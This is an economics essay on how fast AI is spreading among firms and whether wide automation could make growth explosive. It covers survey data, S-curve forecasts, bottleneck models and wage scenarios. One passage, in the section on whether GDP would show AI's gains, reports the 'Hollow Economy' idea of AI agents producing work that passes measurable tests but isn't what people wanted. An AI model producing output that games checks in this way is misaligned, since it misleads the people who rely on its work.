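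After the second change, the share of firms that said they used the technology fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share that didn't know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, use rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small drop probably reflects confusion about the new name. In the following survey, 25.0% of firms said yes.

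These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. Willison found that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32% of all employees.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because their respondents are different. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI, but that over a third of them worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026, but its customers may not be typical either.

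Use also differs among countries and age groups. About 15% of people in the European Union used AI for work in 2025, but only 8.4% of Bulgarians, according to 24 Chasa. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI that year, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). The younger group will be in their forties by 2050, so some of the spread will come from older workers retiring.

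### When 90% of firms might use AI

The share of people or firms using a new technology often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. The usual version is the logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when one plots the log-odds of the share:

*log-odds = ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) = constant + speed × time*

About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The log-odds of a firm using AI therefore rose from −1.52 to −1.27, a rate of 0.38 a year. If they kept rising at that rate, 90% of firms (log-odds of 2.20) would be using AI in a little over nine years, around 2035.

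The newest data before the change of name give an earlier date, but the result depends heavily on the period chosen.

| Period | Share of firms using AI | Rise in log-odds per year | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 18% to 22% | 0.38 | 2035 |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 | 2033 |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | 17.3% to 19.5% | 0.32 | 2037 |
| May to October 2026 | 19.5% to 24.6% | 0.71 | 2031 |

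Older data support a date near 2033. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the narrower question. Since the share was then only around 10%, its log-odds rose by about 0.55 that year, close to the annual rate since November.

The OECD projects that about 45% of firms in its member countries will use AI by 2030, and over 80% of large ones, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. This is slower than the American trend, which would reach about 70% that year. If the OECD's projected pace continued, adoption in its member countries would reach 90% around 2040.

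All these dates assume that nearly every firm will eventually use AI, which one year of data can't confirm. If only 60% of firms ever used it, an S-curve could still pass through the same two figures for November and October, but it would reach about 54% at the end of 2030 and then flatten out.

### Why use says little about depth

AI has already spread among workers faster than personal computers did. Gallup found that 52% of American employees used AI at work in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, according to 24 Chasa. The technologies Arnon based his timing on took about a decade to reach 40 to 50% of workers. But chatbots are easier to try, because they need only a browser, whereas personal computers were expensive.

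Many AI users don't use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An October update, reported by 24 Chasa, covered almost 9,000 executives in seven countries. It put use at 78% of firms, but the executives thought AI had added only about 0.2% a year to productivity.

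Small businesses also use AI more often than they fully integrate it. In a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs training program, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% of the AI users had AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and 73% spent nothing or less than $100 a month on AI.

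Large companies are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion had moved beyond trials of agents and were scaling them, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents seem to be spreading quickly at large companies, even though most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no benefit from AI. We would expect this pattern if the benefits were delayed, as in the J-curve, but also if the technology were disappointing.

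The depth of AI use may not follow an S-curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve disappears when one measures how intensively people use a technology. Forecasters therefore can't use the date when 90% of firms use AI to infer when AI will have transformed their work.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better measure of how deeply it has spread. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects AI to assist 40% of American work hours in 2050, or 62% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. If the 52% of employees who use AI at work did so for 1.5 hours a week, as the executives did, the current share would be about 2%. The true figure could be several times higher, since programmers probably use AI much more than executives do.

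The economists' forecast implies a large but slow increase in AI use. If the Census trend continued, AI would still assist less than half of work hours 17 years after 90% of firms had begun using it. This pace is closer to that of electrification than to the one Aschenbrenner expects for AI remote workers.

AI assistance can also save very little labor or a great deal. Arnon starts by assuming that AI saves a quarter of the labor in each assisted hour, in which case assistance with 40% of hours would save 10% of all labor. If the forecast counts only hours that people work, it also leaves out work that AI has taken over completely. Suppose AI did 30 of every 100 hours of work alone and helped people with 43 of the other 70. The assisted share would be 61%, almost the same as the economists' forecast for rapid progress, but people would be doing 30% less work.

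### What would show that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies

Another rise in the Census figures would be weak evidence, because a firm can count as a user after drafting one email. A regular survey of work hours would be more useful, especially if it separated work that AI assisted from work it did alone. If the AI-assisted share of American work hours rose linearly from 2% in 2026 to 40% in 2050, it would reach about 8% in 2030. The economists' forecast would look much too slow if the share were 25% by then. A share below 8% would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

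Productivity data could show how long reorganization takes. AI Frontiers estimates that electricity took 40 years to integrate and computers took 20. Researchers could compare firms that widely adopted AI agents in 2026 with similar firms that didn't. If the adopters were clearly more productive by 2031, AI would have moved through the J-curve far faster than either technology. If researchers found no difference by 2036, early investment would be an unlikely explanation.

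Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, a forecast that researchers can check in early 2029. Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did. In 2023, they had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Productivity is harder to predict than use, however, because firms can buy AI tools more easily than they can benefit from them.

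New firms would provide the clearest test of the remote-worker argument. If AI worked like a remote employee, firms with very few staff could take customers from established ones within a few years in fields like bookkeeping or translation, where licenses matter little. If these new firms had a fifth of such markets by the early 2030s while medicine and law had hardly changed, licensing and liability would be the main remaining obstacles. If they had failed even in bookkeeping, the more likely explanation would be that AI still couldn't do the whole job.

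## Would wide automation make growth explosive?

Estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to around 30, and slow adoption explains only part of the gap. The low estimates come from treating AI as a tool that makes some tasks cheaper, and the high ones from treating it as a workforce that factories can build. The tasks that machines still can't do largely determine which is closer to the truth.

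### How economists reach a low estimate

Daron Acemoglu's estimate uses a result from the economist Charles Hulten:

*gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks*

Making a task cheaper lowers total costs in proportion to the task's share of them. If deliveries make up 10% of a bakery's costs and a better van makes them 30% cheaper, total costs fall by 3%, and the bakery can make about 3% more bread for the same money. Hulten's rule is the same calculation for a whole economy. It works well for small savings but less well for large ones.

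Acemoglu's estimated saving of 27% applies only to labor, which makes up a little over half of production costs, so the saving in total cost is about 15%. Multiplying this by the 4.6% of tasks he expects firms to automate gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, puts the gain at no more than 0.66%.

Acemoglu thinks even a ten-year gain of 0.66% could be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Hard tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. AI can learn from many examples what a good summary looks like, but there may be no agreed way to treat a patient with four illnesses. If hard tasks make up a quarter of the affected work and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the gain would fall to about 0.54%.

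The calculation is a reasonable estimate for the AI of 2024, but it holds AI's capabilities fixed. Like Arnon's, it also leaves out new goods and faster research, which matter more after 2035. A drug for a previously untreatable disease, for example, doesn't reduce any existing cost. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum critique, points out that Acemoglu himself lists four ways AI could raise productivity, including automating more tasks and making workers better at the tasks they keep.

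### When machines can replace workers

The case for explosive growth starts from a limit on ordinary investment. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, because nobody is free to run the extra ones. Countries can build machines quickly, but their workforces grow slowly. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, this limit would disappear. Countries could then use their output to build more machines, which would produce more output, and so on.

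Replacing workers isn't enough to make growth explosive, however. If machines do everything, then

*growth of output = growth of output per machine + (share of output invested × output per unit of capital − wear)*

A unit of capital here means a dollar's worth of machines and buildings. Suppose people invest 20% of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses these values for the American economy. If machines never improved, output would grow by only 3% a year.

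But machines do improve, and if output per machine grew by about 4% a year, growth would start at 7%, reach 15% after about 17 years and pass 30% after about 34. If people invested half of output instead of a fifth, growth would start at 19% and pass 30% after about 11 years. Full automation in 2035 could therefore bring explosive growth in the 2040s or the late 2060s, depending on how much people invested. Robots that paid for themselves faster than today's machines would bring the date forward.

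Research strengthens the loop, because doubling the number of machines and AI workers would double research as well as the output of goods. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, doubling research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 26%, since ideas get harder to find. But that gain comes on top of the doubled output, so the economy would more than double each time its inputs doubled. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it would make growth speed up.

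Several well-known papers develop this argument, with different conditions:

- **Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019)** treat AI as the latest form of automation. Growth can become explosive in their model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks can prevent it if some tasks remain.
- **Trammell and Korinek (2020, later revised)** derive conditions under which extensive automation would change how fast an economy can grow. A central one is how easily machines can take the place of people.
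- **Davidson (2021)** emphasizes the loop from output to research and back to output. He thinks this loop drove faster growth in the past, when more food supported more people and more people had more ideas.
- **Erdil and Besiroglu (2023)** argue that AI able to do most human work would restore the loop, because companies could add AI workers as fast as they could build computers. They take bottlenecks and regulation seriously as objections.

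Korinek has since divided the research loop into improvements in chips, software and technology in general, according to a Chinese-language summary from ShanghaiTech University. He thinks automating a moderate share of research could be enough if all three improved together, in line with the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

More automated research might not mean proportionally better research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields but also helps competitors overtake each invention sooner. Under some conditions in the model, firms first try more radical ideas as AI does more of the research, then retreat to safer ones. The paper also cites a study of scientific articles from 1980 to 2025, in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers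 as others, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%.

### Why a few slow tasks could hold back everything else

A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play Beethoven as it did 200 years ago. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could take jobs in industries where productivity has grown. Live music has therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and economists now call it Baumol's cost disease. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend more of their money on the output of industries where productivity hasn't improved, and growth in the whole economy slows toward the pace of those industries.

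Jones (2025) applies the same idea to AI, arguing that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Economists call these tasks weak links or bottlenecks. A product can fail because one part arrives late or one inspector misses a fault, however well everyone else works.

The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. At an elasticity of zero, a shortage of wheels limits the number of cars no matter how many engines there are. At one or above, enough engines could make up for any shortage of wheels. Between zero and one, extra engines raise output, but only up to a limit.

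Suppose machines can suddenly produce unlimited amounts of some tasks, which had made up a share *s* of all costs. If nothing else changes, output can rise by at most

*(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, this is simply 1 ÷ (1 − s). Automating half the economy without limit would double output, and automating 99% of it would raise output 100-fold.

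| Share of costs automated | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold (1.5% a year) | 2-fold (3.5%) | 8-fold (11%) |
| 90% | 2.7-fold (5.1%) | 10-fold (12.2%) | 1,000-fold (41%) |
| 99% | 7.2-fold (10.4%) | 100-fold (25.9%) | 1,000,000-fold (about 100%) |

The rates in brackets spread each gain evenly over 20 years and exclude growth from other causes. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth from automation would stay below 30% a year over that period even if 99% of the economy produced unlimited output. At 0.75, automating 90% of the economy would push it above 30%.

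These ceilings make the economists' modest survey forecasts easier to understand. The economists expected rapid AI progress to add about one percentage point to annual growth in the late 2040s. Sustained for 20 years, that would raise output by about 22%. The formula gives the same gain if machines produce unlimited amounts of 18% of the economy at an elasticity of 0.5, or 37% of it at 0.3. An economist could therefore forecast 3.5% growth and still expect AI to be extraordinarily good at a large share of work. That forecast is harder to defend if robots can also do most physical tasks.

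Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, while two other studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms in those studies could also respond by automating new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat the results as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks.

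Spending on computers also suggests an elasticity below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so even an unlimited amount of it would make the economy only about 2% larger if the elasticity were 0.5.

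### What happens when freed workers move

The ceilings in the table are calculated as if people who lose their tasks to machines do nothing useful afterward. But many would move into the remaining work, which changes the result a great deal.

In a simple model, people start out doing all the work and every task matters equally. Machines then take over 90% of the tasks and do them without limit. If every freed worker moves into the remaining 10%, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor, and output is ten times what it would be if the workers didn't move. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the total gain is 100-fold instead of 10-fold. Over 20 years, that is growth of 25.9% a year instead of 12.2%. If freed workers move in the same way, automating half the tasks gives a 4-fold gain, and automating 99% gives a 10,000-fold gain.

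Few economies could move people that completely. If only half of the freed workers could do the remaining tasks, the gain from automating 90% would be about 55-fold. A former accountant can learn to look after children fairly quickly, but not to perform surgery, so gains would be smallest where the remaining work takes years of training.

Jones and Tonetti apply the ceiling to office work. They assume that AI does all cognitive tasks, worth about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18%. If all the office workers then moved into physical jobs and doubled the labor available there, the gain would be nearly 50%. That is still far from explosive, because there would be no more machines, factories, vehicles or buildings than before.

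### What past automation suggests

Automation has been going on for two centuries without making growth explosive, which could mean that AI won't either. To estimate how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

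Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it gains nothing at the moment it switches. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving while people improve slowly. They estimate that in private business, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. The United States would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. Better machines on the old tasks would have added less and less to output as the other tasks held back production. This result supports the theory of bottlenecks, but it also implies that extending automation to new tasks is very valuable.

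In earlier work, Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) offer a possible explanation for the steady growth of the past. When machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks get cheaper and capital's share of income falls. Automating more tasks raises that share. If the two effects balance, growth can stay constant even as machines take over more work. AI could upset the balance by speeding up automation.

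The historical estimates are sensitive to the assumed rate of automation. If firms had automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving little evidence that machines improve faster. The results have also changed between drafts. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives a gap of at least 5 points, compared with 3 across all industries in the March version. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February seminar, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The authors label the paper preliminary.

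### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti used these estimates to simulate the American economy. In their model, more automation leads to more ideas, and more ideas make more tasks worth automating. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, while in the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
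|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Explosive growth | Not within about 75 years | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti also tried one version in which machines eventually do every task and another in which they never do 3% of tasks. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, but growth then explodes in the first version and falls toward 0.5% a year in the second. On these assumptions, whether some tasks always require humans hardly affects a forecast for 2050.

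In the faster simulation, growth explodes after about 40 years. If automation reached the computer industry's pace in 2035, the same delay would put the explosion around 2075. Income becomes infinite at that point, which is impossible, so the date only marks when the model stops describing anything real. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, well above recent US growth, so the economy is evidently not on that path yet.

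For the version in which the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, Jones and Tonetti give a simple measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

*feedback = (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth*

Growth eventually explodes if the feedback is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year, output growing by 3%, and automation at 1.7%, the estimate for the American economy's past, the feedback is just under 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, it is about 2. The threshold is an automation rate of 1.75% a year, so the American estimate is just below it. Given how ChatGPT produced that estimate, nobody can tell which side of the threshold the economy is on.

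Growth can still become fast eventually if the feedback is just below the threshold. Jones and Tonetti's full calibration gives a feedback of 0.95 for private business, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run. A feedback of 0.9 would imply 9%. But growth approaches these rates too slowly for them to matter to forecasts of this century.

Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI could be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, even though American growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. But he argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that limit output. For example, a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of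 AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes this argument as a strong reason to expect modest effects in the medium term. That is a fair reading for the 2030s, but the argument is of little help in predicting growth in the 2050s.

### Why bottlenecks might not last

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects machines to automate work sooner than Jones considers, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest simulation in the draft it discusses reached 13% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also says that the two groups disagree mainly about how important bottlenecks are. Someone who expects AI to handle nearly every task soon won't find a slow historical rate of automation very relevant.

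Bottlenecks also give companies a strong incentive to remove them. If machines made most goods almost free, people would spend most of their income on whatever machines couldn't do, so a company that automated even part of that work would have an enormous market. Jones and Tonetti's simulation includes only part of this effect. Firms in it automate when wages rise, but a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks, so researchers can't concentrate on the one that limits production. A model that let them do so would probably produce faster growth.

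Firms can sometimes avoid a bottleneck task. A builder who can't find enough electricians might buy rooms that a factory has already wired. Consumers can also switch, for example from concerts to recordings. Such changes take time, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is probably higher over 30 years than over three. Studies of past substitution may miss this, and they can't include methods that only capable AI would make possible.

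But effort won't remove every bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sports. A good enough robot could do the wiring, but it couldn't replace athletes for the many fans who want to watch people. If 3% of an economy's tasks stayed human for this sort of reason, and all tasks mattered equally, output could still rise 33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or over 1,000-fold if everyone moved into those jobs. A small share of human tasks would therefore limit how rich the economy could become, but it wouldn't prevent decades of very fast growth.

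Checking AI's work could be a more serious bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of doing a task with AI is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The time engineers and auditors have for checking would then limit AI's useful output, much as doctors' time does where the law requires them to approve each case. Catalini, Hui and Wu also warn that using AI to check AI could create false confidence if both made the same mistakes. Their argument is theoretical, and it is weakest where a cheap test can catch errors. It would also be weaker if AI became reliable enough that insurers accepted its work without human checks.

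Even if machines did every task, some inputs would still be scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, assume that production needs both thinking and physical equipment. In their model, human thinking limits output while AI is only a tool. Once AI can do all the thinking, computers and robots become the slowest-growing essential input. Growth then depends on how fast hardware can be built, which could be much faster than the workforce grows but much slower than software improves.

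### Energy, land and materials

Hardware needs energy, land and minerals. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists all three among the things that could stay scarce after AGI, but doesn't estimate how much they would limit growth. The formula for bottleneck tasks gives a rough idea.

Suppose land and natural resources earn 5% of all income and their supply can't increase. If all other inputs became unlimited, output could rise at most 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach the 20-fold limit in less than 12 years and the 3.6-fold limit in about five. Fixed resources would therefore allow explosive growth for years but not for decades.

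The supply of most resources can grow. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, and companies can mine poorer ores if prices rise. For the 2040s, the more important limit is how quickly people can build power plants and mines. If output grew by 30% a year and each unit of output needed 5% less energy every year, energy use would still rise more than eightfold in a decade. No large country has expanded its energy supply that fast.

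Land in a popular city is the clearest exception. AI can't create more plots with a view of Central Park, so richer people would only bid up the price. Taller buildings and better transport would help, but spending on location could still take a growing share of income even as other things became very cheap, much as Baumol described for live music.

### Would GDP show the gains?

GDP statistics could understate AI's benefits, exaggerate them, or be accurate but look disappointing. Suppose people spend half their money on AI services and half on human care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. If AI services grow 100-fold and care doesn't grow, real GDP only doubles, and AI's share of spending falls to 1%. Doubling AI services again adds just 0.5%. The statistics would be correct, because people who already have plenty of AI services gain little from more.

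Genuine errors in GDP come mostly from new products and from things that nobody buys. To calculate real growth, statisticians compare the price of the same product in different years. They can't do this for a cure that didn't exist before, so much of its benefit never appears in the figures. GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. If a household robot cooked dinner every night, GDP would include the purchase of the robot but not the meals, and it would fall if the family stopped going to restaurants. Ruan treats GDP as only a partial signal of progress because an abundant digital product can be extremely useful and still cost almost nothing.

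Output figures could also overstate growth. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Hollow Economy" in which AI agents produce a lot of work that passes measurable tests but isn't what people wanted. If firms paid agents to write millions of reports that nobody could check, recorded output might rise while its real value didn't. A firm that used the reports to make goods for sale would eventually notice the problem, so this seems more likely in public services and long projects, where mistakes take years to appear.

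Measurement errors could easily hide the difference between 2% and 3% annual growth, but probably not between 2% and 30%. Ten years of 30% growth would make output almost 14 times larger, which would be hard to miss in electricity use, construction and the number of vehicles. Growth that fast could go unnoticed only if nearly all of it were in digital services, which would require people to value those services far more than the bottleneck argument implies.

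### The numbers that would settle it

Much of the disagreement is over the elasticity of substitution between tasks, how fast machines take over human work, how much of that work they never take over, and what share of output people invest. How much AI speeds up its own research and how fast robots can build robots would mainly affect the pace of automation.

Researchers could estimate the elasticity from spending on tasks that AI has already taken over, such as routine translation. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 100-fold fall in the price of a task should cut its share of total spending to about a tenth of its earlier level. If the elasticity is above 1, the share should rise. Total spending on AI is rising quickly as its price falls, but this is weak evidence of a high elasticity because firms keep finding new uses for AI, as they did for computers in the late 1990s before computers' share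 of income fell. Researchers could avoid this problem by following a fixed list of tasks for ten years.

Measuring the rate of automation requires better data than a language model's estimates for 1950. A statistical agency could visit the same sample of workplaces every year and record which tasks still needed a person. Machines would take over half of the remaining human tasks in about 40 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, or in about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4%. If the measured rate doubled by the early 2030s, economic growth near 10% around mid-century would become a serious possibility. If it stayed below 2% while AI's abilities kept improving, Jones and Tonetti's slower path would look about right.

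The same visits could show where displaced workers go. If most found productive jobs in the remaining bottlenecks within a few years, the gains could be several times larger than the simple ceilings.

Investment is easier to track because national accounts already report it. Growth of 30% would be difficult to reach by 2050 if people kept consuming 80% of output, unless machines became much cheaper to make. A lasting rise in the investment share from 20% toward 40% or 50%, funded by actual profits, would therefore be an early sign that growth might become explosive.

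The share of work that stays human is the hardest to estimate, since no test today can show what machines will never do. Researchers could at least separate technical limits from human preferences by offering customers the same service from a person and from a machine, at equal measured quality, and tracking how many pay extra for the person as machines become more familiar. If that premium faded within a few years, as it has for bank tellers and travel agents, the remaining bottlenecks would mostly be technical.

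## Would people still have paid work?

If machines did most tasks, the economy could become enormously rich while people earned very little from work. Someone willing to work for almost nothing could probably always find something to do, so it is more useful to ask how much the work would pay.

### How automation can raise or lower wages

Suppose software takes over the invoices at a bookkeeping firm. The firm needs fewer hours of bookkeeping, which economists call the displacement effect. But its services also get cheaper, so customers may buy more of the work that people still do, such as tax advice, which is called the productivity effect. The software may also create new work, such as investigating the payments it flags. Ruan reports that Autor and colleagues (2024) found that new occupations arise unevenly, depending on whether inventions assist workers or automate their tasks.

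Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how the balance between displacement and productivity can turn. In their model, every task matters equally and a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a worker would. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, and until the wage falls to what a machine earns,

*output per worker = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ K + (1 − a)²)*

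*wage = (output per worker × (1 − a))²*

where *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is capital per worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the formulas give these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Share of income going to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
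| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because machines are plentiful and people can concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Once 90% of tasks are automated, each remaining task has ten times as much labor as at the start, so labor is only slightly scarcer than capital, and at about 91% it is no longer scarcer. Between 80% and full automation, output rises by only about 14%, but wages fall by almost three-quarters.

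Investment can delay the fall in wages by keeping labor scarce. Labor stays scarce as long as capital per worker is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of tasks machines can do. This threshold is 9 units when machines can do 90% of tasks and 99 units when they can do 99%, and no amount of capital is enough once they can do all of them.

### When wages would collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of them as computing power grows. If there is no limit, some work will always be left for people, and wages can keep rising as long as enough of it remains.

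| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks | Collapse after about 3 years |

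In a collapse, workers earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. With the paper's parameters, that is a little over a third of the starting wage. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), an overview of the same scenarios, notes that wages can fall this way even if full automation never comes. The 20-year and 5-year timelines are illustrative, since they come from a guess about AGI that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

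How fast automation can go without hurting wages depends heavily on investment. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising in the long run only if capital grows by a higher percentage. Capital in the simulations eventually grows by 18% a year. That seems to allow much faster automation than in the past, since Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7% a year for American business and about 4% for the computer industry.

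But capital grows that fast only because people in the model end up saving more than half of their income and machines pay for themselves in about two years. With Jones and Tonetti's values for investment and wear, capital would grow by 3% a year. At that rate, automation at the computer industry's pace would eventually push wages down to what machines earn, unless the machines kept improving.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, better technology makes everyone more productive, and wages can start growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter but don't combine them in one model.

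They also doubt that new kinds of job would keep wages up. Writing prompts for AI is a new job, for example, but it consists of old tasks such as deciding what one wants, reading a result and judging it. Machines that could do all the basic tasks could do any new combination of them. This objection is strong under full automation but much weaker before then, when a new job can include tasks that machines still can't do.

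### The cost of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. In the long run,

*wage = price of compute × compute needed to do the person's work*

If a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping with $2 of compute, no firm will pay a human bookkeeper much more than $2 an hour, unless its customers prefer a person. But her wage doesn't fall to zero, because hiring her frees $2 of compute for something else. If she can also look after children, which would take a machine $12 of compute an hour, she can earn up to $12 an hour by changing jobs. People therefore move toward the work that costs the most to do by machine.

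People could still be paid for physical work for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model so that physical tasks can require far more compute than office work. If they require enough compute, people can keep doing them even as the economy grows, and labor's share of income stays above zero. Growiec and colleagues likewise think a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers.

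If compute also made other goods and services 15 times cheaper, a $2 wage would buy what $30 buys now. Land would be an exception, so rent could take up much of a worker's pay.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages there. This assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone that also needed land or energy would have to outbid the AI economy for them. The result applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose most of their pay.

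Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's workers start without any machines, and wages never fall below that starting level in either model. But Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that have already almost tripled their wages, and the collapse takes that gain away. Today's workers also have machines, so Restrepo's result does not rule out a large fall in their wages.

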